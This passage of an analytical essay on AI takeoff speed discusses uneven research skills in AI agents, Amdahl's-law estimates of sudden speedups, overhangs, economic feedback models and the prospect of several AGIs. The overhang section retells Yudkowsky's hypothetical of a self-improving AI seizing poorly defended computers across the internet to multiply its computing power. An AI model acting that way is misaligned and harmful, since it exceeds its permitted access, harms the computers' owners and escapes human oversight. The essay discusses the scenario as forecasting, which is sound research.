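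When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the agent chose a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole model budget in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that they had failed. But some of the faults would be serious in any paper, such as concluding that a method is impossible after trying a few versions of it.

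OpenAI's internal data fit this picture only loosely. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote between January and August 2026, but choosing a project may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines.

### The effect on the speed of research

Anthropic's figures show larger gains in output than in the pace of research. Its engineers merge eight times as much code, and its research staff estimated in March 2026 that AI let them produce about four times as much. But in its August 2026 risk report, the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). All three figures could be correct. By Amdahl's law, if half the work became four times as fast and the other half stayed the same, research as a whole would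 be 1.6 times as fast.

Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

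Anthropic believes that AI advances mostly through incremental work, with major ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, arriving years apart. It argues that progress can therefore keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good research judgement. If Claude did the incremental work and people chose the directions, each person could direct far more research.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI research needs constant brilliant insights. It is less convincing as a reply to Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents failed at more ordinary decisions, such as when to use a larger dataset or go back to an earlier idea. Incremental research also requires those decisions every day.

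### Whether the weak skills are improving

Anthropic tested this kind of everyday judgement on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, or in about 17 more of the 129 moments.

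At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Choosing moments by how well the researcher did skews the results, in the model's favour when the researcher made a mistake and against it when they chose well, so a fair comparison would need a random sample of decisions. The rise from 51 to 64% between the two models is more informative, because both faced the same moments. It suggests that models' judgement is improving, though more slowly than their ability to speed up code.

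A later experiment on the speedrun found much larger differences between models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs of 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 training steps and tried to approach the human record of 2,600. The table shows the best result for some of the models.

| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap closed |
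|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |

Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested them better. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one poor result, or mistook their own programming errors for flaws in the idea. Stronger models repeated tests with doubtful results and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 also combined pairs of changes that had each made results worse, and found that some pairs helped. It had closed about 41% of the gap after a day and kept improving for more than a week, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had settled on a direction within hours.

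This is good evidence that AI is getting better at judging experimental results, at least when it has a score to guide it. The agents started well short of the human record, which made progress easier than in METR's test, and they knew that a better method existed. None of them invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect generally continued only the most promising runs beyond the first day, so the table shows what a model can achieve at its best rather than in a typical run.

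People still direct much of the work on each new model, so improvement from one model to the next doesn't show that AI can repair its own weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could do so on a small scale. After their pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the agents' logs and asked it to improve the harness so that the same failures would not happen again. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems. It could write the code for a better harness, but its judgment about what to change was poor, and that was the weakness it was supposed to repair.

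If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use their verdicts as a score to train agents to make better research decisions, which Kirgis and colleagues think could bring quick progress. The AI reviewers in their study rejected two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. A simple first check would be to give them the human authors' papers as well. If they can tell the difference, research judgement will become another measurable target, and AI has improved very quickly on such targets.

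## Whether closing the last gap would cause a jump

If developers did find a way to train research judgement, people would no longer have to make the decisions that hold AI's other research skills back. Those skills could then take full effect within weeks, so uneven skills can also be a reason to expect a more sudden takeoff:

1. An AI system far surpasses people at most of a job but still needs them for one part of it.
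2. The human part sets the pace, so further gains in the strong skills have little visible effect.
3. Developers repair the weak skill quickly.
4. All the strong skills then take effect together.

*Conclusion:* output jumps, even though only one skill has changed.

### How large the jump could be

Amdahl's law gives the size of the jump. The table shows how much faster a research project becomes if people do their part at the usual pace and AI does the rest 10, 100 or 1,000 times as fast.

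| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

If AI is 100 times as fast, raising its share of the work from 90% to 100% in one step makes the project about eleven times as fast as before. If AI takes over the last tenth in small steps, the speedup rises steeply but continuously, through 17 and 50, to 100.

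The jump also depends on how good the strong skills have become. If AI does a share p of the work N times as fast as people, closing the whole gap at once multiplies the speed of the project by

N × (1 − p) + p

With p at 90%, the jump is 1.9-fold for AI that is 10 times as fast and about 101-fold for AI that is 1,000 times as fast. Making the AI faster while people still do a tenth of the work adds little overall speed at the time but makes the eventual jump much larger.

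These are jumps in the pace of research. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum post on takeoff, distinguishes them from sudden gains in ability. If research became eleven times as fast overnight, AI would be no more capable the next morning, but after a year it would be ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Chip shortages and training time would make the real lead smaller.

### The last gear

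Yudkowsky's older version of the argument is about general intelligence as a whole. In *Hard takeoff* (2008), he took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

He called it only a light suggestion. The two lines separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to build up, so the difference may come from a long series of changes. Evolution also cannot build a brain that works only once the last part is added, because every generation has to survive with the brain it has. In *Cascades, cycles, insight*, he guessed that modelling other minds improved our ancestors' models of themselves, which eventually made language possible, and that language led to politics and a contest of wits. A cascade like this can still be quick, but it has intermediate stages that an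 observer could notice.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a newer version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human brains grew gradually to three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans became able to travel to the moon. They admit that nobody knows which change mattered, and conclude that nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold. They also suggest that people may have needed a mixture of abilities, each of which had to be good enough. AI might already have most of that mixture and lack only something like long-term memory, in which case the last ability to arrive would look decisive only because it came last.

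Christiano's answer, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, does not settle the matter. As *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out, there very probably were simple changes that made our ancestors much better at accumulating culture. For AI, the question is whether developers would overlook such changes. They search more deliberately than evolution did, but only for improvements they know how to recognise.

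In 2008 Yudkowsky also expected a break when AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, rather than merely rewrite its own code. AI in 2026 is roughly between the two, since it codes much better than it chooses problems. One reader replied that if takeoff has to wait until AI can rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. The reader added that self-improvement will start more gradually if people add cognitive skills one at a time.

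### Reverse salients

Mollick's version doesn't depend on a theory of general intelligence. The historian Thomas Hughes studied the growth of electrical systems and noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a *reverse salient*. Mollick applies the idea to AI on One Useful Thing. A persistent weakness can make it look as if AI will never do a job, but it also shows AI companies where to concentrate their effort. When they fix it, the whole system advances suddenly.

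His main example is presentation slides. Language models could already turn a book into a good outline, but they had to make the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, that was good enough to draw each slide as a single picture. AI could suddenly make attractive slides in almost any style, though it had become no better at summarising books.

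This shows that the mechanism is real, at least on a small scale. But the slides still had flaws, users could not edit them, and the older method had been improving too. Mollick doubts that superhuman slides and analysis would replace consultants, because their work also involves unwritten rules and getting people to agree. He expects many more jumps like this, and notes that each one so far has revealed more tasks that need people.

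Another of his examples shows why the size of a gap matters more than its existence. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. It took two days to do what would normally take about twelve years of human work. The model could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so an expert still had to deal with those cases. If that takes the expert two more days, closing the gap would only halve the total time. If it takes sixty days, closing the gap would make the whole process 31 times as fast. (Both figures for the expert are invented.)

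### Overhang

An *overhang* is a stock of something useful that a new ability can draw on immediately. The usual example is hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software, so many more systems can soon follow the first. Usage of the term varies, and *Taboo “compute overhang”* advises defining it or avoiding it.

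Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need another fifty years to complete its planned improvements to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if it then improves itself only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five. He added that each later improvement would also be worth more because it would apply to a much larger system.

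Idle hardware is a weaker reason to expect a jump than it was in 2008, because AI companies now compete for chips and use them heavily. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a related point about copying. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at once, but on most of them it replaces a slightly worse one. A new AI model would likewise take over chips that were running its predecessor. Easy copying can amplify a jump with another cause, but it is hard to see how it could produce one by itself.

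The most important overhang for uneven AI is the stock of strong skills. These keep improving while the weak skill holds the work back, so the longer the weak skill takes to fix, the larger the jump. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises a talk in which Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg reached a similar conclusion about AI as a whole. They argued that an early takeoff is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one, because less hardware is available when the software arrives. Uneven skills could therefore delay a takeoff and also make it more sudden.

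An overhang can be used up gradually, however. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of an AI that suddenly understands language and can read every existing book. Developers have since trained several generations of language models on a large part of what people have written. Each generation understood language better than the last and learned more from much the same text.

### Why the gap may close gradually

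Closing one gap can produce the full speedup at once only if it is the only gap. Companies run many kinds of research projects, which need different skills and so stop needing people at different times. Suppose a company has ten equal projects, people still do 10% of the work in each, and AI does the rest 100 times as fast as people would. Closing all ten gaps together would multiply total output by about eleven. If they close one by one, the largest single step would roughly double it.

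Having many gaps smooths progress much less when they all lie within one project. If AI is 100 times as fast as people and ten gaps, each 1% of the project's work, close one after another, closing the first makes the project only about 10% faster, but closing the last doubles its speed. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, closing the last gap makes the project eleven times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, automating even a very small remaining human task can cause a very large jump if the AI is fast enough.

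A better reason to expect a smooth rise is that AI usually helps people with a task before it can take the task over. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a project at 100 times human speed and people do the rest, so the project runs at 9.2 times its original pace. If AI help makes people twice as fast at their part, the project runs at 17 times the original pace. If the help makes them five times as fast, it runs at 34 times, and at twenty times as fast it runs at 71. When AI then takes over the last tenth, also at 100 times human speed, the pace only rises from 71 to 100 times the original.

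AI Impacts discusses a similar argument about self-driving cars. By the time these cars are safe enough to replace human drivers in all conditions, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Cycling could then become much safer as soon as the cars spread. AI Impacts replies that this effect cannot usually be large, because one kind of system often replaces another but large jumps are rare. People can also use a new technology's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers do with computer navigation.

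But AI Impacts concedes that people cannot use all of AI's strengths in this way. A computer that reacts very quickly but steers badly cannot make a human driver react faster. The same problem arises in research when every step depends on a human decision, because AI's speed between decisions is mostly wasted. This is the strongest part of the argument for a jump, and it depends on how often people have to step in.

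History also makes large jumps look unlikely. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which one advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress on a measure people cared about. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes such jumps to two causes. Few people may have been working on the problem, as with early aircraft, or the technology may do nothing until every part is in place, as with nuclear weapons. The first cause hardly applies to AI, because many people work on it. The second also fits badly so far, because AI systems with poor judgement are already useful in research.

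Economic incentives should also smooth the change. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such guns would be very expensive and offer only slightly better value for money than earlier ones. Similarly, a company that expects an elevenfold gain from one missing skill should accept a slow and expensive version of it first. This argument fails if nobody knows how to make even a poor version.

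Frequent releases divide the remaining change into smaller steps. If a skill takes two years to reach human level and companies release a model every three months, an elevenfold rise becomes eight steps of about 35% each. This works only if the skill improves gradually. If one new training method produces the whole improvement, the entire rise will arrive in the next release.

### What a decisive gap would require

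A jump large enough to make the takeoff sudden would need all of the following to be true:

1. The weak skill is needed throughout the research, so the work cannot go around it.
2. People, extra experiments and cruder versions of the skill are poor substitutes.
3. The skill goes from poor to good within about one generation of models.
4. No other shortage, such as a lack of chips, takes over as the limit straight away.

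The last condition is hard to meet even if a skill meets the other three. For example, if removing the human bottleneck would otherwise make research eleven times as fast, a limited supply of chips could still hold the speedup to a factor of two.

### Candidates for the missing ability

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses a list of missing abilities from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: understanding language as people do, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action and managing one's own mental activity. The post then gives the example of an AI that has the first three abilities but manages its own mental activity poorly. Christiano would expect this AI to be reasonably capable. Yudkowsky's side would expect it to be much less capable, because they think the abilities work properly only in combination.

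Current agents are an imperfect test of this. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested managed their time and budgets badly but still did nearly all the engineering, which is closer to what Christiano would predict.

Research judgement easily meets the first condition, but the evidence suggests that it improves gradually. Newer models did moderately better on Anthropic's test of research decisions and were better at testing ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun. Neither result covers choosing a whole line of research, where a sharper change is still possible.

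Even a gradual improvement in judgement could have a sudden effect on unsupervised work. Suppose an agent adopts 1,000 changes to a program, and each makes the program 1% better if the agent judged correctly and 1% worse if it did not. An agent that is right 45% of the time ends with a program about a third as good as the original. At 55% the program becomes 2.6 times as good, and at 65% it becomes 19 times as good. Researchers avoid most of the damage by testing changes and undoing the bad ones, so the threshold at about 50% matters mainly where tests are slow or unreliable.

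The clearest recent example of a jump involves memory. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled after a change of harness. But that was one test of short-term memory, and in most work AI already has partial substitutes for long-term memory, such as written notes and long documents. Better memory will probably remove many small obstacles at different times.

Learning on the job, or *continual learning*, is the strongest candidate. It means turning experience into lasting skill without waiting for the next round of training. Mollick thinks it may prove harder than researchers expect, while Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If Anyone Builds It* that something may "click" once AI has it. Continual learning could help repair other weaknesses, because a system that learns from its mistakes can improve at whatever it does badly. If thousands of copies could also combine what they learned, each would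 benefit from far more experience than any person could have.

Developers can already train each new model on records of what earlier models did, which is a slow substitute for learning on the job. Lessons from one job can reach every copy within months. Faster learning would shorten that delay, but it would also need computing power, and models using the first methods may retain facts better than skills or lose some older abilities as they gain new ones. Learning on the job therefore seems more likely to arrive gradually than in a single jump, though the evidence is thinner here than for judgement or memory. A strong sign of a jump would be a model that becomes much better at an unfamiliar job after a month of doing it, without a new release from its developer.

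## From AI research to every other field

AI that could learn an unfamiliar job in a month might eventually learn every job, but the feedback loop requires much less general ability than that. An AI system could be far better than any person at AI R&D and still be a poor lawyer or event planner. Such a system would speed up its own development without being a superintelligence.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

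Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's capabilities into a *narrow* kind, which helps to improve algorithms, and a *broad* kind, which produces economic output. Better algorithms can raise both, but only the narrow kind feeds back into research. Acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is therefore self-sustaining if the total elasticity, calculated with narrow capabilities alone, is above 1. Acceleration in broad capabilities has a different condition:

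total elasticity + change in pass-through > 1

The *pass-through* is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The second term is the percentage by which the pass-through changes with each 1% rise in efficiency. It is negative if each further improvement in algorithms helps less with ordinary work than the one before.

Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2 and the change in pass-through is −0.5 (both values are invented). The sum is 0.7, so the condition fails. Each time efficiency rises tenfold, its growth rate is multiplied by about 1.6, while the growth rate of broad capabilities halves. AI research would speed up while progress in other fields slowed.

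Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if fields outside AI research lack data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so existing methods might produce superhuman algorithm designers but not superhuman managers. They admit this division is too clean. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, and might later spread to the rest.

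The acceleration could also stop early, which they call a *growth spurt*. If AI can improve only the part of an AI system that uses half its computing power, then even reducing that part's use to zero only halves the total. Some programs also have a natural limit. A routine that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) presents Davidson's model, in which AI automates AI R&D sooner than other work. The model gives about a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. For the same transition in AI R&D tasks, the chance is about 30%. The transition across all cognitive tasks is likely to be shorter because AI would already have automated more than 20% of AI R&D when it began, and so would be speeding up its own progress.

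### The case for rapid spread

People who expect AI to spread quickly from research to everything else argue roughly as follows:

1. AI that surpasses the best human researchers can invent better training methods and produce artificial training data.
2. AI is weak in other fields because its training does not suit them or because data is scarce.
3. Better methods and artificial data can make up for both.

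*Conclusion:* AI will surpass people in every field soon after it surpasses them at AI R&D.

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of this argument. In this version, robotics might take longer and regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but automated AI engineers would themselves solve any remaining problems that prevented everything from being automated.

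The argument depends most on its third premise. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a discussion between Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, considers whether skills learned where data is plentiful, such as games and code, will transfer to fields where it is scarce. Cotra described how the premise could be true, suggesting that after ten million practice runs on video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer.

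A difference of that size would matter a great deal. If 1,000 copies of an AI worked in law firms and each finished one case a week, they would need about 190 years to gather ten million examples but only ten weeks to gather 10,000. More copies would also shorten the wait, if enough firms agreed to take them. But however many copies there were, they could not learn within ten weeks how a three-year case will end.

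### Practice in real organisations

Narayanan thinks that AI will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can develop. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want a system to practise on them while it still makes mistakes. He adds that errors do more harm in some work than in others. A research assistant that writes a flawed report wastes some of the reader's time, whereas a shopping agent that makes a mistake spends the user's money.

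Cotra replied that AI's unreliability may come from one or two missing abilities, especially noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. If AI reached human level at these, developers might not have to remove mistakes field by field with huge amounts of data. She expected AI's skills to even out eventually, perhaps all at once, because AI companies mainly want to build a general and flexible system rather than a series of good products.

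Narayanan had seen no evidence that more computing power could make AI reliable without new innovations. This does not count against capabilities spreading rapidly from AI research to other fields, because a superhuman AI researcher would supply such innovations. His point about real organisations is harder to answer, because an AI that invents an excellent way of learning from experience may still have to wait for the experience.

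They agreed on several kinds of evidence that would count against the speed limit. One was an AI that learned a real-world skill, such as planning weddings, almost entirely in a laboratory. Another was an agent that shopped reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because Narayanan did not expect cost to remain an obstacle for long. He also said it would be a big shift if a general personal assistant worked well without special preparation by 2025 or 2026.

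The evidence since then is mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games efficiently, which fits Cotra's view that AI could come to learn from little data. But it scored low on business workflows, which suggests that this ability has not yet made it as good at office work. Neither result shows how much a superhuman AI researcher could improve transfer between the two kinds of task.

Some fields also have no fixed standard to surpass. Narayanan pointed out that running a company successfully means having an edge over rivals, and a rival can use the same AI. As AI takes over some tasks, people's jobs shift towards what it can't yet do. Cotra accepted this but thought that people might still have to leave high-level strategy to AI to compete, and would then be chief executives in name only.

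Companies could try to put off giving AI practice in the outside world for as long as possible. Cotra worried that they would use AI mainly to speed up AI and hardware research, and neglect products that would be easier to build once AI was much more capable. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed AI has to do much of its learning in real use. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay, adds that products help pay for training and produce useful data. However, income from AI research tools could cover some of the training cost, and those tools would give AI little experience of other work.

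### Uncertainty that only tests can remove

In physical fields, a brilliant researcher may still have to wait for an experiment. Peter Higgs and others predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964, but physicists did not detect it until 2012. Luuk (2026) uses this example in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* and tries to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery when tests take a fixed time.

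In Luuk's simulation, a researcher repeatedly picks an idea and tests it. The researcher's intelligence, β, is the probability of picking the best idea available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. If a share r of the ideas would work, the chance of success on each test is

β + (1 − β) × r

The table applies this formula to an ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one with a β of 0.9.

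| Share of ideas that would work | Tests per success, ordinary | Tests per success, superintelligent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | 10 | 1.1 | 9 times |

The speedup grows down the table only because the ordinary researcher wastes more tests. The superintelligent researcher always needs about one test per success and can't shorten the test. Luuk calls this a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Intelligence adds little when good ideas are easy to find. It gives a large advantage over people when good ideas are hard to find, but progress may still be slow in calendar time.

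In one set of simulations, a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones. Both totals are roughly the length of nine tests, so the work would take about two months if each test took a week, and about eighteen years if each were a two-year clinical trial.

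The exact limit on the speedup means less than it seems to, because it depends on the β assumed for the ordinary researcher. β is a probability and can't exceed 1, so nobody can be more than ten times as fast as a researcher whose β is 0.1. If the ordinary researcher's β were 0.001, the limit would be 1,000 times. Luuk chose the β values rather than measuring them, and on very hard problems people's chance of picking the best idea may be tiny. A real superintelligence might also design one experiment that settled many questions at once, which the simulated researcher can't do. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and discoveries made by combining earlier ones.

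The point about waiting still holds despite these objections, but waiting affects some fields far more than others. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. Even there, required approvals can remove much of a superintelligent researcher's advantage. When the simulation included ten steps that needed authorisation, its lead over the ordinary researcher in digital work fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The faster researcher loses more because it has so little wasted time to cut. Waiting for experiments and approvals could therefore leave AI far ahead in software and mathematics but much slower to progress in medicine.

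### Linked research sectors

AI research could also transform other fields without AI becoming superhuman in all of them. More efficient software makes AI workers cheaper, and cheaper AI workers can help design better chips, which run more AI workers. The extra output pays for more research and more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors connected in this way.

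With only two sectors, software and chips, the arithmetic is simple. Let a and d be the strength of the feedback within each sector, and b and c the strength of the links from each to the other, all measured as elasticities. If a and d are both below 1, neither sector can sustain acceleration by itself. Together they can if

b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

With invented values of 0.8 for a and 0.5 for d, the right-hand side is 0.1. The two sectors then accelerate together if both links have a strength of 0.4, which gives a product of 0.16, but not if both have a strength of 0.2, which gives 0.04. So even if the software loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, as the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, links to other sectors might make up the difference.

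Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three AI-driven feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. But expanding chip production requires building factories, so each cycle of that loop could take years even if the loop is strong enough to accelerate progress.

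Davidson and colleagues are best known for a simple simulation in which the economy reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. A *singularity* here is a vertical asymptote in economic output, which in practice means very rapid growth within about six years.

The same four economists explain the assumptions in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Whether growth is explosive in the model depends on three things:

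- the share of today's income that goes to labour
- how quickly research in each sector runs into diminishing returns
- the share of tasks in each sector that AI does

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13%. At 8%, the economy's steady growth rate doubles. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods, because hardware research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly. An economy just above the threshold could still take many decades to reach the singularity.

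These low thresholds depend heavily on how tasks combine. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so a huge amount of work on a few tasks can always raise total output. Suppose AI does 5% of the work in a sector and then does a million times as much of it, while people do the same amount as before. With an elasticity of 1, the sector's output doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by about 5% and can't rise further unless people do more or AI takes over new tasks.

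Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important and say that the six-year calculation leaves them out. They answer that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. That is a reasonable answer for economic growth, but it assumes that AI keeps spreading beyond software, so it can't also be evidence that AI will spread. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, so it skips the stage at which weak research skills might hold AI back.

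AI might avoid a bottleneck by doing the work in a new way, instead of learning to do it as people do. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug companies in the 1990s, which avoided the expensive research of Western companies by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. The change still took years of trial, regulation and adaptation. AI could shorten some of that time by reducing human delay, but factories and regulators would also have to change.

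### Years of progress per calendar year

Fast and slow views are easier to compare when both use the same unit. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in physical technology by mid-2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would then make in each calendar year.

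| View | AI software | Physical technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Vastly superhuman AI within months | Little change at first, then centuries of progress in months, weeks or days |
| Slow takeoff | Progress accelerates once AI also automates the physical work behind it | Visible gains before the full automation of science, and an unrecognisable world within years |
| No takeoff | No explosion | Somewhat faster than before, or only as fast |

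A century of progress in a month is 1,200 years of progress per calendar year. A century in five years is 20 years of progress per calendar year, which people would call a slow takeoff, although it would still be faster than anything in history. Even some people who want to slow AI down have high rates in mind. Cotra considers it a benefit if society gets a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before it has to deal with that of 2200, which would be 50 to 100 years of progress per calendar year.

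*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a 60% chance that full automation of AI R&D would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Progress in physical technology could speed up far less in the same year, because it requires laboratories and factories as well as ideas. A single figure for takeoff speed would hide this difference.

The two rates can also change differently over time. On the fast view, Cotra expects AI's cognitive abilities to rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, while physical technology hardly changes for much of that time and then leaps ahead. People inside an AI company might therefore see a smooth takeoff while everyone else sees a sudden one.

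This form of the fast view assumes that superhuman AI needs very few slow experiments to produce new technology. If Luuk's point about waiting holds for most physical technology, years of progress in AI would not turn into centuries of progress elsewhere within months. But AI could concentrate on the technologies that take the least time to test, and it could run many experiments at once if it had enough equipment.

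### Several uneven AGIs

The LessWrong commenter who doubted a fast and smooth transition expected a period in which people and several AGIs would jointly shape the superintelligence that followed. Such a period is easy to imagine if AI capabilities are uneven. One company's system might be superhuman at designing algorithms but need people to run laboratories and build data centres. Another company's system might be worse at algorithms but better at long projects. People and AIs would together decide what to train the next systems to do, how to test them and who should control them.

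Several AGIs can exist during this period only if the passage is long compared with the leader's advantage over its rivals. If the leader is three months ahead, its rivals would go through nearly every stage of a two-year passage before the leader reached superintelligence, but the leader would finish a two-month passage before they began. The same three-month lead also represents more progress when progress is faster.

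| Years of progress per calendar year | What a three-month lead is worth at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months |
| 3 | 9 months |
| 20 | 5 years |
| 1,200 | 300 years |

Whether people matter during the period depends more on how uneven AI's skills are. AI with no weak skills could pass through a slow takeoff without needing people's help. If AI has a weak skill, people have a part in the work until the weakness is gone, provided that the work needs the skill and AI can't find a way around it. People who aren't better than AI at anything might still have influence through law, through ownership of things like chips, or because they approve the experiments.

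So the period requires uneven AI and a takeoff that is slow compared with the gaps between developers, though it could still be fast by ordinary standards. A one-year takeoff might be enough. If companies trained a new generation of AI every three months, people would have about four chances to choose its data, goals and safety tests. They might have little time to learn from one choice before making the next.

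Several AGIs need not lead to several superintelligences. If one company's system is the first to cross the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, its lead can grow even if all the systems were similar a few months earlier. If the leader has to wait for chips, outside experiments or practice in real organisations, its rivals have a chance to catch up. The leader's weaknesses in fields outside AI research help its rivals only if it needs those fields to make further progress.

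There might also be few people involved. If companies use their best systems mainly for internal research, as Cotra feared, their own staff would make most of the choices, and governments might learn of them late. Narayanan said he would change his mind about how gradual the effects would be if companies were seen giving AI broad authority over teams, purchasing and money. Both wanted companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally, which would let outsiders see such a period while it was happening.
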